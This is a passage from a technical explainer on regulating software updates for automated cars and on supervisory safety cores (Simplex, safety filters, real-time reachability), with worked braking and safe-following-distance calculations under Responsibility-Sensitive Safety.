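The Alliance makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that rules about a company's processes set no minimum for how well the car performs, and that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR expects. The first claim is hard to dismiss, because the GTR lets each country decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests, so a reviewer might approve a system without seeing it drive. The Alliance gives no figures for the second claim, and its members would bear the cost of the reviews. It also warns that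 heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements.

The harm caused by delaying an update depends on what the update is for. In the earlier example, the old cyclist defect injured one person every ten days, and the fix had a 2% chance of containing a fault that would injure ten people before the company stopped it. During a 30-day review, the old defect would injure three people. Even a reviewer who caught every such fault in the fix would prevent only 0.2 injuries on average, so the review would have to take less than two days to prevent more injuries than it caused. Delaying a new comfort feature with the same risk would injure no one, so the same review would reduce injuries by 0.2 on average, however long it took.

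There is a case for treating urgent safety fixes differently from updates that add functions or change how the car drives. An authority could allow the immediate release of an urgent fix and examine it afterwards, as long as the manufacturer files a full list of the changes and includes no new features. It could require review before release for the other updates. Manufacturers would be tempted to label too many updates urgent, but an auditor can check that label against the complaints and crash reports that supposedly made the fix necessary.

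Prior approval is also less of a burden for software that seldom changes. A driving system that gets a new neural network every month would be under review much of the time. A brake controller that changes once in five years could undergo even a slow, thorough review without delaying much else.

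## How a supervisory core overrides the driving system

Engineers cannot yet completely verify realistic learned systems, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A supervisory core limits what the driving system can make the car do, so engineers need to formally verify only the core.

### The three parts of Simplex

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while a machine was running. It has three parts:

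- The advanced controller does the normal driving. In a car this is the driving system, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The fallback controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop in the lane. Engineers verify it before release.
- The switching logic decides, many times a second, which of the two controls the car.

The supervisory core consists of the switching logic and, usually, the fallback controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second set of brakes. The student can drive freely as long as the instructor can still step in.

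Some fighter aircraft already carry a similar system, with a human pilot as the unproven controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016, and the aircraft dived towards the Arizona desert. The system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the desert. Neither this system nor a core in a car needs to identify the cause of a danger before intervening, so a core can protect against software faults that nobody foresaw.

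### The recoverable region

The supervisory core has to keep the car out of situations where a crash has become unavoidable, as well as out of crashes themselves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable region is the set of situations from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle safe. A situation here means everything relevant to the next few seconds, such as the car's position, speed and heading and the obstacles around it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, define the region R by two conditions:

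- R contains no unsafe state, such as a collision.
- If the fallback controller takes over anywhere in R, the car stays in R from then on.

The second condition makes the guarantee last. Without it, the fallback might avoid the first obstacle but leave the car unable to avoid the next.

The region depends on both the road and the fallback. A fallback that can steer around an obstacle has a larger region than one that can only brake, which gives the driving system more freedom, but steering also makes the fallback harder to verify.

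### One control cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 42 metres ahead. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The core makes ten decisions a second.

1. The core reads the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle.
2. The driving system, which has failed to recognise the obstacle, proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.
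3. The core predicts the result. In a tenth of a second, the car will be 39.99 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20.2 metres per second.
4. The core tests whether the fallback could still stop the car from there. It would need 40.8 metres, so it couldn't.
5. The core rejects the command, and the fallback brakes.

If the driving system had commanded a constant speed, the car would have ended the cycle 40 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second. The fallback would have had just enough distance to stop the car, so the core would have allowed the command.

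A core can't predict exactly what the car will do, because sensors are imprecise and tyre grip varies from road to road, so it has to consider every outcome its assumptions allow. Phan, Yang and colleagues give the exact test in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. Every state the car could pass through during the decision period must be safe, and every state it could be in at the end must lie in the recoverable region.

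The core needs to check more than whether the car will hit something in the next tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second, that check first raises an alarm 2 metres from the obstacle. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that it may then be too late to keep a machine with inertia safe.

The core must check that the car will still be in the recoverable region one whole decision period ahead. A core that checked only the current state would accept the acceleration at 42 metres, where the car is still recoverable. One cycle later, the car would need 0.8 metres more than it has to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about 10 km/h despite full fallback braking. With half a second between decisions, it would hit at about 40 km/h. A slow core therefore has to intervene earlier than a fast one. For a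 car at constant speed, a core that decides every half second has to start braking at less than 50 metres from the obstacle, compared with 42 metres for the faster one.

If the car starts inside the recoverable region and every cycle passes this test or ends in fallback control, the car stays in the region however bad the driving system's commands are.

The proof becomes harder when separate controllers steer and brake. A fallback that brakes in a bend relies on another controller to steer. If the driving system keeps steering, the proof has to allow for any steering command it might give. The alternative is to switch the steering to a fallback at the same moment, which Phan and colleagues call coordinated switching. In their study of a small rover, the fallback for planning sends the rover back to its last charging station when the battery runs low. The fallback for navigation has to take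 over too, because only that controller is guaranteed to get the rover there on the remaining charge.

### When the driving system gets control back

The simplest rule is to return control to the driving system as soon as its proposed command passes the test. Mehmood and colleagues allow this. It is safe in that every executed command has passed, but it can make the machine switch back and forth. When Maderbacher and colleagues tried their method on a pair of water tanks with a controller that always added water, the system ended up switching rapidly between that controller and the fallback with the tanks nearly full. A car following a slower vehicle at the edge of the recoverable region could similarly apply and release its brakes in quick succession.

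In Musau and colleagues' design, a fallback controller takes over after the driving controller proposes a single unsafe command. It returns control only after the driving controller has proposed safe commands for 30 consecutive control periods, which is 1.5 seconds at 20 periods a second. This delay prevents rapid switching, though the fallback sometimes drives for longer than it needs to.

A driving system that has given good commands so far may still fail in the next situation. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore estimate the set of situations that the system can handle safely by itself. When the car leaves this set but can still get back to it, their method corrects the system's commands until the car returns. In simulated city traffic from nuPlan, a test suite based on recorded driving, this reduced safety incidents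 by 48% compared with the uncorrected system.

Neural networks estimate both sets, so the method lacks the proof that a Simplex core is supposed to provide. Engineers would also have to estimate the sets again for each release, because a new version of the driving system can handle different situations from the old one. Counting 30 safe periods works the same after every update because it requires no knowledge of the driving system.

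### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Full braking is an excessive response to a command that is only slightly too fast. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three ways to modify a learned controller's actions. A safeguard can restrict the controller to verified actions from the start, replace an unsafe action with a verified one (as Simplex does), or adjust an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Engineers call the last kind of safeguard a safety filter.

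Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures the safety margin and is zero at the edge of the permitted region. The command has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. While the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the driving system proposed.

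In the stationary-obstacle example, let h be the distance that would remain after the fallback stopped the car. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the inequality becomes a ≤ 5(h/20 − 1), where a is the car's acceleration in metres per second squared.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
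| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full fallback braking) |

The switching core lets a car continue at constant speed until it is less than 42 metres from the obstacle, then brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared. The filter starts braking gently just inside 60 metres. This is more comfortable and gives the traffic behind more warning, but the filter changes the driving system's commands more often. Engineers can delay the braking by choosing a larger α. At α = 10 per second, the filter allows constant speed down to 42 metres, as the switching core does.

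The guarantee depends on choosing a suitable margin. If h were just the distance to the obstacle, again with α = 1, the car at 20 metres per second would satisfy the inequality until it was 20 metres away, although it needs 40 metres to stop. Xu and colleagues identify this failure to look far enough ahead as the main weakness of existing barrier filters. In dense traffic, there may be no command within the limits of the brakes and steering that satisfies the inequality, in which case the guarantee is lost.

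They solve this by calculating the margin along an imagined manoeuvre in which every vehicle brakes to a standstill on its route. They tested the method in simulation with learned software that coordinates several connected cars. On maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented all the collisions that the software caused without it. On recorded roundabout traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered software caused no collisions and its median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The proof assumes that all the automated cars cooperate and exchange their positions and routes by radio without delay, conditions that today's mixed traffic doesn't meet.

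A safety filter can also restrict a car more than safety requires. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares filters in simulated races between one-tenth-scale cars, with 1,000 races for each filter. A filter that considered only safety kept the car safe in 98.2% of races but allowed an average of one overtake per race. A filter that also considered whether the car could get ahead and stay there was about as safe, at 98.0%, and allowed an average of 9.6. Much of the first filter's restriction was therefore unnecessary for safety. However, both filters failed in about one race in fifty, which would be far too often on a road.

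*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making the filter stricter when the driving software is less confident. In preliminary experiments with one-tenth-scale cars, this approach matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions the filter was designed for. Outside those conditions, it was as safe as the most cautious fixed filter. But the safeguard then depends on the software it supervises, so an update that made the driving system overconfident would also make the filter too lenient.

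### Calculating the region in advance

Engineers can calculate the recoverable region before release and store it in the car. Maderbacher and colleagues did this for simulated versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks, with a fallback that steered to the centre of the track and stopped. A desktop computer took about 20 minutes to calculate the initial region. Checking a command against it took about 10 milliseconds.

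Such calculations have to be cautious, so the stored region is smaller than the true one and causes unnecessary interventions. A controller that followed the racing line, close to the edge of the track, kept proposing to leave the stored region. Each time, the program tried to prove that the fallback could also keep the car safe from the new position. If the proof succeeded, the program added that position and its surroundings to the region. The first lap needed many of these proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each.

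The fallback intervened more often when the program tried to add larger areas at a time. Over seven and a half laps, the smallest additions led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 interventions. Additions four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions, because it is harder to prove that a large area is safe.

Each proof took up to a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a car without enough computing power could use the fallback and do the proof later. Because the core is supposed to change rarely, engineers could collect the rejected situations from the fleet, do the proofs at headquarters and include the results in the core's next version.

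A racetrack suits this method because its edges don't move. The simulated car also had no traffic around it and could change speed instantly, so its fallback never had to account for braking distance. On a public road, the core has to combine what engineers calculated in advance with the positions of newly detected obstacles.

### Calculating it while driving

In the car, the supervisory core relies mainly on real-time reachability. In every cycle, a program calculates all the positions the car could reach in the near future and checks whether any of them overlaps with an obstacle. Musau and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car and in simulation. The program looked one second ahead, based on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second, and had 25 milliseconds to finish. It enclosed the possible positions in boxes and repeated the calculation with finer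 steps while time remained. It assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction.

This test is looser than the one in the exact Simplex design. It shows that holding the proposed command for one second won't cause a collision, but not that the fallback could recover afterwards. The fallback was an unverified program that steered towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped within half a metre of an obstacle.

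In the simulation, three different controllers took the role of the driving system. Each drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 set-ups, which varied in speed, number of cars and presence of obstacles.

| Driving controller | Runs with a collision, no core | Runs with a collision, with core |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
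| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The core helped most with the controllers that crashed most, but it made the safest controller worse. With the core, that controller had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed with two cars on the track, where it had never crashed without the core. This is possibly because the fallback was driving most of the time there and went more slowly than the other car, which may have run into it.

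Looking further ahead eliminated all collisions in later experiments, but the fallback then had to drive much more of the time. The calculation also missed up to about 3% of its deadlines, depending on the computer and the settings, because it ran on an ordinary operating system. A core for a real car would need an operating system that guarantees timing.

### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex requires engineers to prove the fallback safe in advance. That is feasible for a controller that only brakes but much harder for one that can change lanes and pull over. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plan during the drive. They call the design Black-Box Simplex because neither controller has to be open to inspection.

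The core always stores one complete plan that it has already checked, for example to brake steadily and remain stopped. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The driving system proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller works out a plan that starts with this command and ends safely, perhaps by pulling over to the side of the road.
3. The core simulates the whole plan, allowing for every disturbance in its model.
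4. If the plan is safe to the end, the core stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the core carries out the next command of the old plan.

Every command that reaches the brakes or steering comes from a plan that passed the check. If the first plan was safe and the checks are correct, the car always has a safe plan left, even if both controllers are faulty, so the fallback controller can be a neural network.

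Engineers must verify the checking program and its model of the car and the traffic. A proof of safety is not enough to make the design useful, because a core that rejected every new plan would be safe but would never let the car go anywhere. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the driving system keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the core accepts every safe plan.

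In a simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With supervisory checks in place, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Road traffic is harder to model than aircraft that all run the same software.

### A core above a learned driver

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a core supervising a neural network that turns camera and laser-scanner data directly into driving commands, a kind of driving system that carmakers now develop. In the driving simulator CARLA, they made the network "miss" a parked obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road.

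When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when the network drove without a core, and in none when a core could brake to a full stop. The car didn't finish the route in the runs with the core either, because the experiment ended once it stopped.

An obstacle in the next lane posed no danger, and the network by itself finished all ten runs. With the core active, the car braked for the obstacle and finished only one run. A modified core used the network's lane markings to tell which lane the obstacle was in, and released the accelerator instead of braking when it was in the next lane. With this core, the car finished seven runs.

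The researchers also tried letting the driving system correct an unsafe command. Before overriding the command, the core sends the driving system information about the obstacle it missed and requests a new command. The core brakes only if the new command is also unsafe. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed the route without an emergency stop in 29 of 39 runs.

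The tests took place in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic, and the proof covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. The version with lane markings is also less independent of the driving system. Bansal and colleagues reasonably argue that a car that gets its lanes wrong isn't safe with any core. Still, they calculate that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, their version can be more dangerous than the original core. If a single neural network does both jobs, an update to it could cause both to fail together.

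### What the guarantee depends on

A proof about a core is a proof about a model of the car. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when the real system deviates significantly from the model, the guarantee is invalid. For a car, several things have to be true:

- The core knows where the car is, how fast it is going and what is in front of it. In the example with 2 metres to spare, an error of 3 metres in the measured distance is enough to cause a collision.
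- The car behaves as the model predicts. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 67 metres to stop instead of 40. A core that didn't know this would start braking at about 40 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h.
- The brakes work, as they did not in the Volvo case.
- Other road users stay within the core's assumptions. If a car swerves into the lane at the last moment, there may be no manoeuvre that avoids it.

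Engineers can make the core more tolerant of errors by allowing for a wider range of speeds, positions and braking forces, but this leaves the driving system in control less of the time. Musau and colleagues measured this effect. With an exact model of the car, the neural network was in control 80% of the time and the fallback 20%. When the core allowed for errors of 30% in the model's parameters, the network's share fell to 45%. When the core also had to estimate the car's position from its sensors and allowed for errors of 45%, the network's share fell to 2%.

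### Is it safe to stop in the lane?

Most of these designs treat a stationary car as safe. This makes the proofs much simpler, because a stopped car can't run into anything and the core doesn't have to predict what happens after the stop. However, a car that stops on a motorway obstructs the traffic behind it. The F-16's fallback has an easier task, since there is usually nothing above the aircraft to hit.

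Suppose a driver follows the example car 20 metres behind it, also at 20 metres per second, and takes 1.5 seconds to react when the car in front brakes. The driver travels 30 metres in that time, so if both cars brake equally hard, they collide. The driver was following too closely, but the crash can still do harm, and the core caused it if there was no obstacle.

Braking is nearly always right when there is a real obstacle ahead, because a collision with it is certain and one from behind is only possible. The choice is harder when there is no immediate obstacle but the driving system has stopped giving usable commands. Slowing down gradually with the hazard lights on would give others more time to react, and pulling over would get the car out of the way. If the car has a driver, the stop can be brief because the driver can take over, but a robotaxi may have to wait for help.

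To pull over, the core must detect whether there is a free hard shoulder and whether a motorcycle is coming up alongside. A core that could do all this by itself would no longer be small. Black-Box Simplex offers a compromise in which a complex planner can generate a plan for pulling over, and the core checks the plan and carries it out if it passes. Otherwise, the core stops the car in its lane, the only manoeuvre that has to work without the planner. The core still needs sensors good enough to check the plan.

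A car should also never stop in certain places, such as on a level crossing. Engineers can add being stopped there to the list of unsafe states. The recoverable region then excludes any situation in which the fallback would stop the car on the rails, so the core lets the car approach the crossing at speed only if the fallback can stop before the rails or has room to clear them. This requires a fallback that can keep driving for a few more seconds and a map that shows where the crossing is.

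## How the core calculates a safe speed and when to brake

The core can calculate the highest speed from which the car could still stop within the stretch of road that the sensors confirm is clear. This limit applies even when no obstacle is in sight, because a broken-down lorry may be standing just beyond that stretch. Other road users move, so the core also needs assumptions about how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might run. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions rather than the arithmetic, which is simple.

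### The highest speed from which the car can stop

Let d be the clear distance ahead, t the reaction time and b the assured deceleration, which is the braking that engineers are confident the car can achieve on the road it is on. The reaction time runs from the moment an obstacle becomes detectable until the brakes take full effect. At speed v, the car covers a distance vt before it brakes and v²/(2b) while it brakes. It can therefore stop if

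vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

In the limiting case the two sides are equal, which gives v² + 2btv − 2bd = 0. The positive solution is the highest safe speed:

v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd).

With 50 metres of clear road, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared (m/s²), the limit is 22.8 metres per second, or 82 km/h. On a wet road where the car can reliably brake at only 4 m/s², the limit drops to 68 km/h.

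The same formula determines when to brake. As the car approaches a stationary obstacle, d shrinks and the limit falls. The core brakes when the limit reaches the car's actual speed.

Suppose the core allows 82 km/h and one of its figures turns out to be wrong:

| Error | Correct limit | Speed at impact from 82 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is 5 m closer than measured | 77 km/h | 28 km/h |
| The brakes take 0.2 s longer to act | 78 km/h | 27 km/h |
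| The road allows 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 68 km/h | 47 km/h |
| All three at once | 61 km/h | 57 km/h |

A 10% error in distance changes the calculated safe speed by only about 5%. But exceeding the safe speed by a small amount can lead to a much larger impact speed, because a braking car loses more speed with each metre as it slows down. Braking at 6 m/s², it loses its last 28 km/h in the final 5 metres. Driving only 5 km/h slower therefore allows for a measuring error that would otherwise cause a crash at 28 km/h.

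The reaction time also has to include the interval between the core's checks. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues used NASA's theorem-proving software to verify a core that stops a vehicle before it reaches a wall. They assumed nothing about the driving controller except that its acceleration had an upper bound. They did not know how often the core had to check until they attempted the proof, which could not be completed without a maximum interval between checks.

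The driving system may also be accelerating the vehicle during the reaction time. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the limit drops from 82 km/h to 80 km/h.

### Following a moving car

A car ahead that is moving needs some distance to stop, and the car behind can count on part of it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made this into a rule. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving. The rule belongs to a larger set that they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and it gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

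d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car, and v_f, the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time;
- a_accel, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car might apply.

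The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the front car is standing still and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the rule reduces to the stopping-distance formula.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The smallest safe gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres, which takes about 2.6 seconds to cover at 30 metres per second.

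When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a machine-checked proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the rule directly as the switching test in a Simplex core.

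The rule suits a small core partly because it deals with one other car at a time. For each neighbouring car, the core calculates the highest acceleration the rule permits. It then uses the lowest of these values, so it never has to analyse the traffic as a whole.

The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it can allow a collision before they get there. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the problem while checking the rule for Intel. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² is behind a loaded lorry travelling at 25 metres per second that can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and does not accelerate in that time, it stops in 71 metres and the lorry in 78, so the formula requires no gap. But the car is faster at first, and unless it starts at least 9 metres behind,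 it hits the lorry while both are braking.

The original proof assumes that the front vehicle brakes harder, so it doesn't cover this case. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for the moment when the speeds become equal and use the larger of the two distances. *ScenePilot* (2026) also takes the larger of two limits. An engineer who tries to shorten gaps by giving lorries a lower b_max needs this correction.

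### Worst cases and usable gaps

The 79-metre figure depends heavily on the chosen values, and published values differ. Each row below differs from the example only as stated, and both cars still travel at 30 metres per second.

| Assumption | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| The example above | 79 m |
| The rear car is sure of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| The response takes 0.3 s | 70 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
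| The front car may brake at 12 m/s² | 98 m |
| The response takes 1 s, with acceleration of 3.5 m/s² | 116 m |

The 0.3-second response time comes from an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). A German regulation allows automated cars to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE's overview of its own standard (2022). The last two rows use figures from Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the notes to an RSS software library. Intel says modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and suggests the last row's values as a conservative starting point.

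For comparison, the safety model in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, begins to indicate a risk at about 75 metres at this speed. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* lists the model's parameter values, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and braking of 7 m/s² by the car ahead.

German drivers learn a simpler rule, which is to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 54 metres here. If every car in a lane kept 79 metres instead, the lane would carry about 1,290 cars an hour at this speed rather than 1,830 (allowing 5 metres for each car's length). Other drivers would also move into the longer gap, and the automated car would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that in the worst case, where the front car might stop instantly, the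 rear car has to treat every moving car as stationary. In the example, this means a gap of 135 metres.

With milder values, the core does not prevent some crashes. Suppose it assumes braking of 6 m/s² and allows a gap of 39 metres. The car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² on cleared tarmac, while the automated car, slightly to one side, has its wheels on packed snow and can brake at only 4 m/s². The automated car responds as the rule requires but still hits the car ahead at about 64 km/h.

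Koopman and colleagues calculated how much the safe gap between two cars can vary. When both travel at 25 metres per second, it is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). If the rear car is on ice and the front car has exceptional grip, it is 727 metres. Because no single gap suits both cases, they propose dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and proving a safe gap for each.

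This makes normal driving possible, but the proof holds only if the car has picked the right class. As a precaution, a car can change class before it has evidence of ice, for example when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

Sideways movement shows the trade-off even more clearly. A car 2 metres wide in a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. Intel assumes that a human driver in the next lane may take two seconds to respond, so to let the two cars pass each other, it must also assume that neither accelerates sideways by more than 0.2 m/s². Any car can swerve much harder than that, so this value reflects the width of the lane rather than what drivers can do.

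### Measured results and IEEE 2846

Some of the caution in the rule for following distance is unnecessary. The rule assumes that the rear car may be accelerating at 4 m/s², although the car can usually detect whether it is accelerating. Intel calculates that at 50 km/h, with a two-second response, this assumption doubles the required gap from 40 to about 80 metres.

*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the maximum acceleration assumed in RSS with the car's latest actual acceleration and added a small gap at standstill. The study simulated the original and modified rules on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai freeways, of which 223 were near-crashes. The modified rule allowed higher average speeds and shorter gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than with the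 human driver. With one of the two controllers, the average shortest time to collision in most near-crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

The change also made acceleration unstable in places, so the researchers had to adjust the controllers. Near-crashes are also a favourable test, because the human drivers had already let the situation become dangerous. Using recorded driving, Ahn and Kim (2022) also found in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* that the original rule requires more space than is needed for safety.

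Intel decided against relying on the car's planned motion, partly because a car can speed up without being commanded to, for instance downhill. This objection is weaker for a supervisory core, which can measure the acceleration and refuse a command to increase it. But the car behind doesn't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so b_max remains a guess.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values define what one driver may expect of another. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is a step towards this. For a set of common situations, it lists the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a safety model must take into account. When the car is following another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. If there is also a vehicle behind, the model must assume a maximum response time, a maximum acceleration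 and a minimum braking rate for its driver.

IEEE's overview gives these bounds as symbols, without numbers, so two companies can both follow IEEE 2846 and keep very different gaps. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how developers can find and justify values. The standard does not cover errors in perception or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

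### A car cuts in

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another car, travelling at 25, moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. With the values from the first example, the safe gap would be 96 metres. If the other car keeps its speed, the automated car avoids a crash by braking at 4 m/s² after half a second. The gap shrinks by about 6 metres before the speeds match.

If the other car instead brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it is in the lane, the automated car hits it, even if the automated car also brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. At impact, the automated car is moving 9 metres per second (32 km/h) faster than the other car. The automated car cannot prevent this by keeping a longer following distance, because the other driver chose the gap.

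Under RSS, a driver who moves sideways into an unsafe gap must stop doing so and is responsible for any resulting crash. The other car must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* says this may mean veering into the next lane.

Steering helps most at high speed. If the tyres can supply 4 m/s² sideways, the car needs 1.4 seconds to move over by 2 metres. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it needs about 51 metres to steer around a stationary object and 84 metres to stop at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, it needs 24 metres to steer around the object and 20 to stop. A core that can only brake therefore fails to prevent some motorway crashes that steering could avoid, but it doesn't have to know whether the next lane is free.

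Regulators also accept that some cut-ins end in a crash. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how UN Regulation 157 uses two driver models to separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones. The automated car has to avoid a crash only in the preventable ones. Both models react only by braking. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in one model, the driver doesn't brake until four conditions show that the other car is a threat from the side. This avoids braking for every car that drifts within its own lane, but it delays the response to a real cut-in.

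### A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car

When a child runs out from between parked cars, the time available depends on how fast the child is moving. Let T be the time the child takes to get from the edge of the parked car to the path of the moving one. The moving car needs t seconds to react and v/b seconds to brake, so it has stopped before the child arrives if

v ≤ b(T − t).

The table assumes 2 metres between the child's hiding place and the car's path, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². The pedestrian speeds come from a review of measurements in IEEE's overview.

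| Pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed from which the car can have stopped | Worst impact speed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average walk at a crossing, 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 22 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Jog, 2.5 m/s | 0.80 s | 11 km/h | 39 km/h |
| Fastest jaywalker in one study, 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | 3 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Fastest runner in the review, 12.4 m/s | 0.16 s | None | 50 km/h |

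A car that allowed for a jogging child behind every parked car would have to drive through most towns at 11 km/h. Koopman and colleagues expect gridlock if cars assume the worst about hidden pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly enter its path, and set the assumed speeds according to the place and who has priority. Without such a right-of-way assumption, the braking formula gives no usable speed on a street lined with parked cars.

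But the assumption doesn't protect a child who behaves differently. Koopman and colleagues suggest adjusting the speed to the evidence, so that a car goes a little slower when children are nearby and very slowly after a ball has rolled into the road. Recognising a ball is a job for the driving system, so a core could more easily enforce fixed limits by place and time, such as 20 km/h outside a school in the afternoon. A lower speed reduces the harm even when it doesn't prevent the collision, since every km/h taken off beforehand also comes off the impact speed.

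### A slippery bend

Tyres have limited grip, and Koopman and colleagues note that the part a car uses to turn in a bend is not available for braking. Taking a bend of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If the total grip allows an acceleration of G, the braking that remains is √(G² − (v²/r)²).

On the wet road with 4 m/s² of grip, the straight-line formula gave a limit of 68 km/h for 50 metres of clear road. But the car can't hold a bend with a radius of 80 metres above 64 km/h, so at 68 it would slide off even with no obstacle ahead. At 64 km/h, cornering would use all the grip and leave none for braking.

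As the car slows, it needs less grip for the bend and can brake harder. Adding up the braking distance on this basis changes the stopping condition to

vt + (r/2) arcsin(v²/(Gr)) ≤ d,

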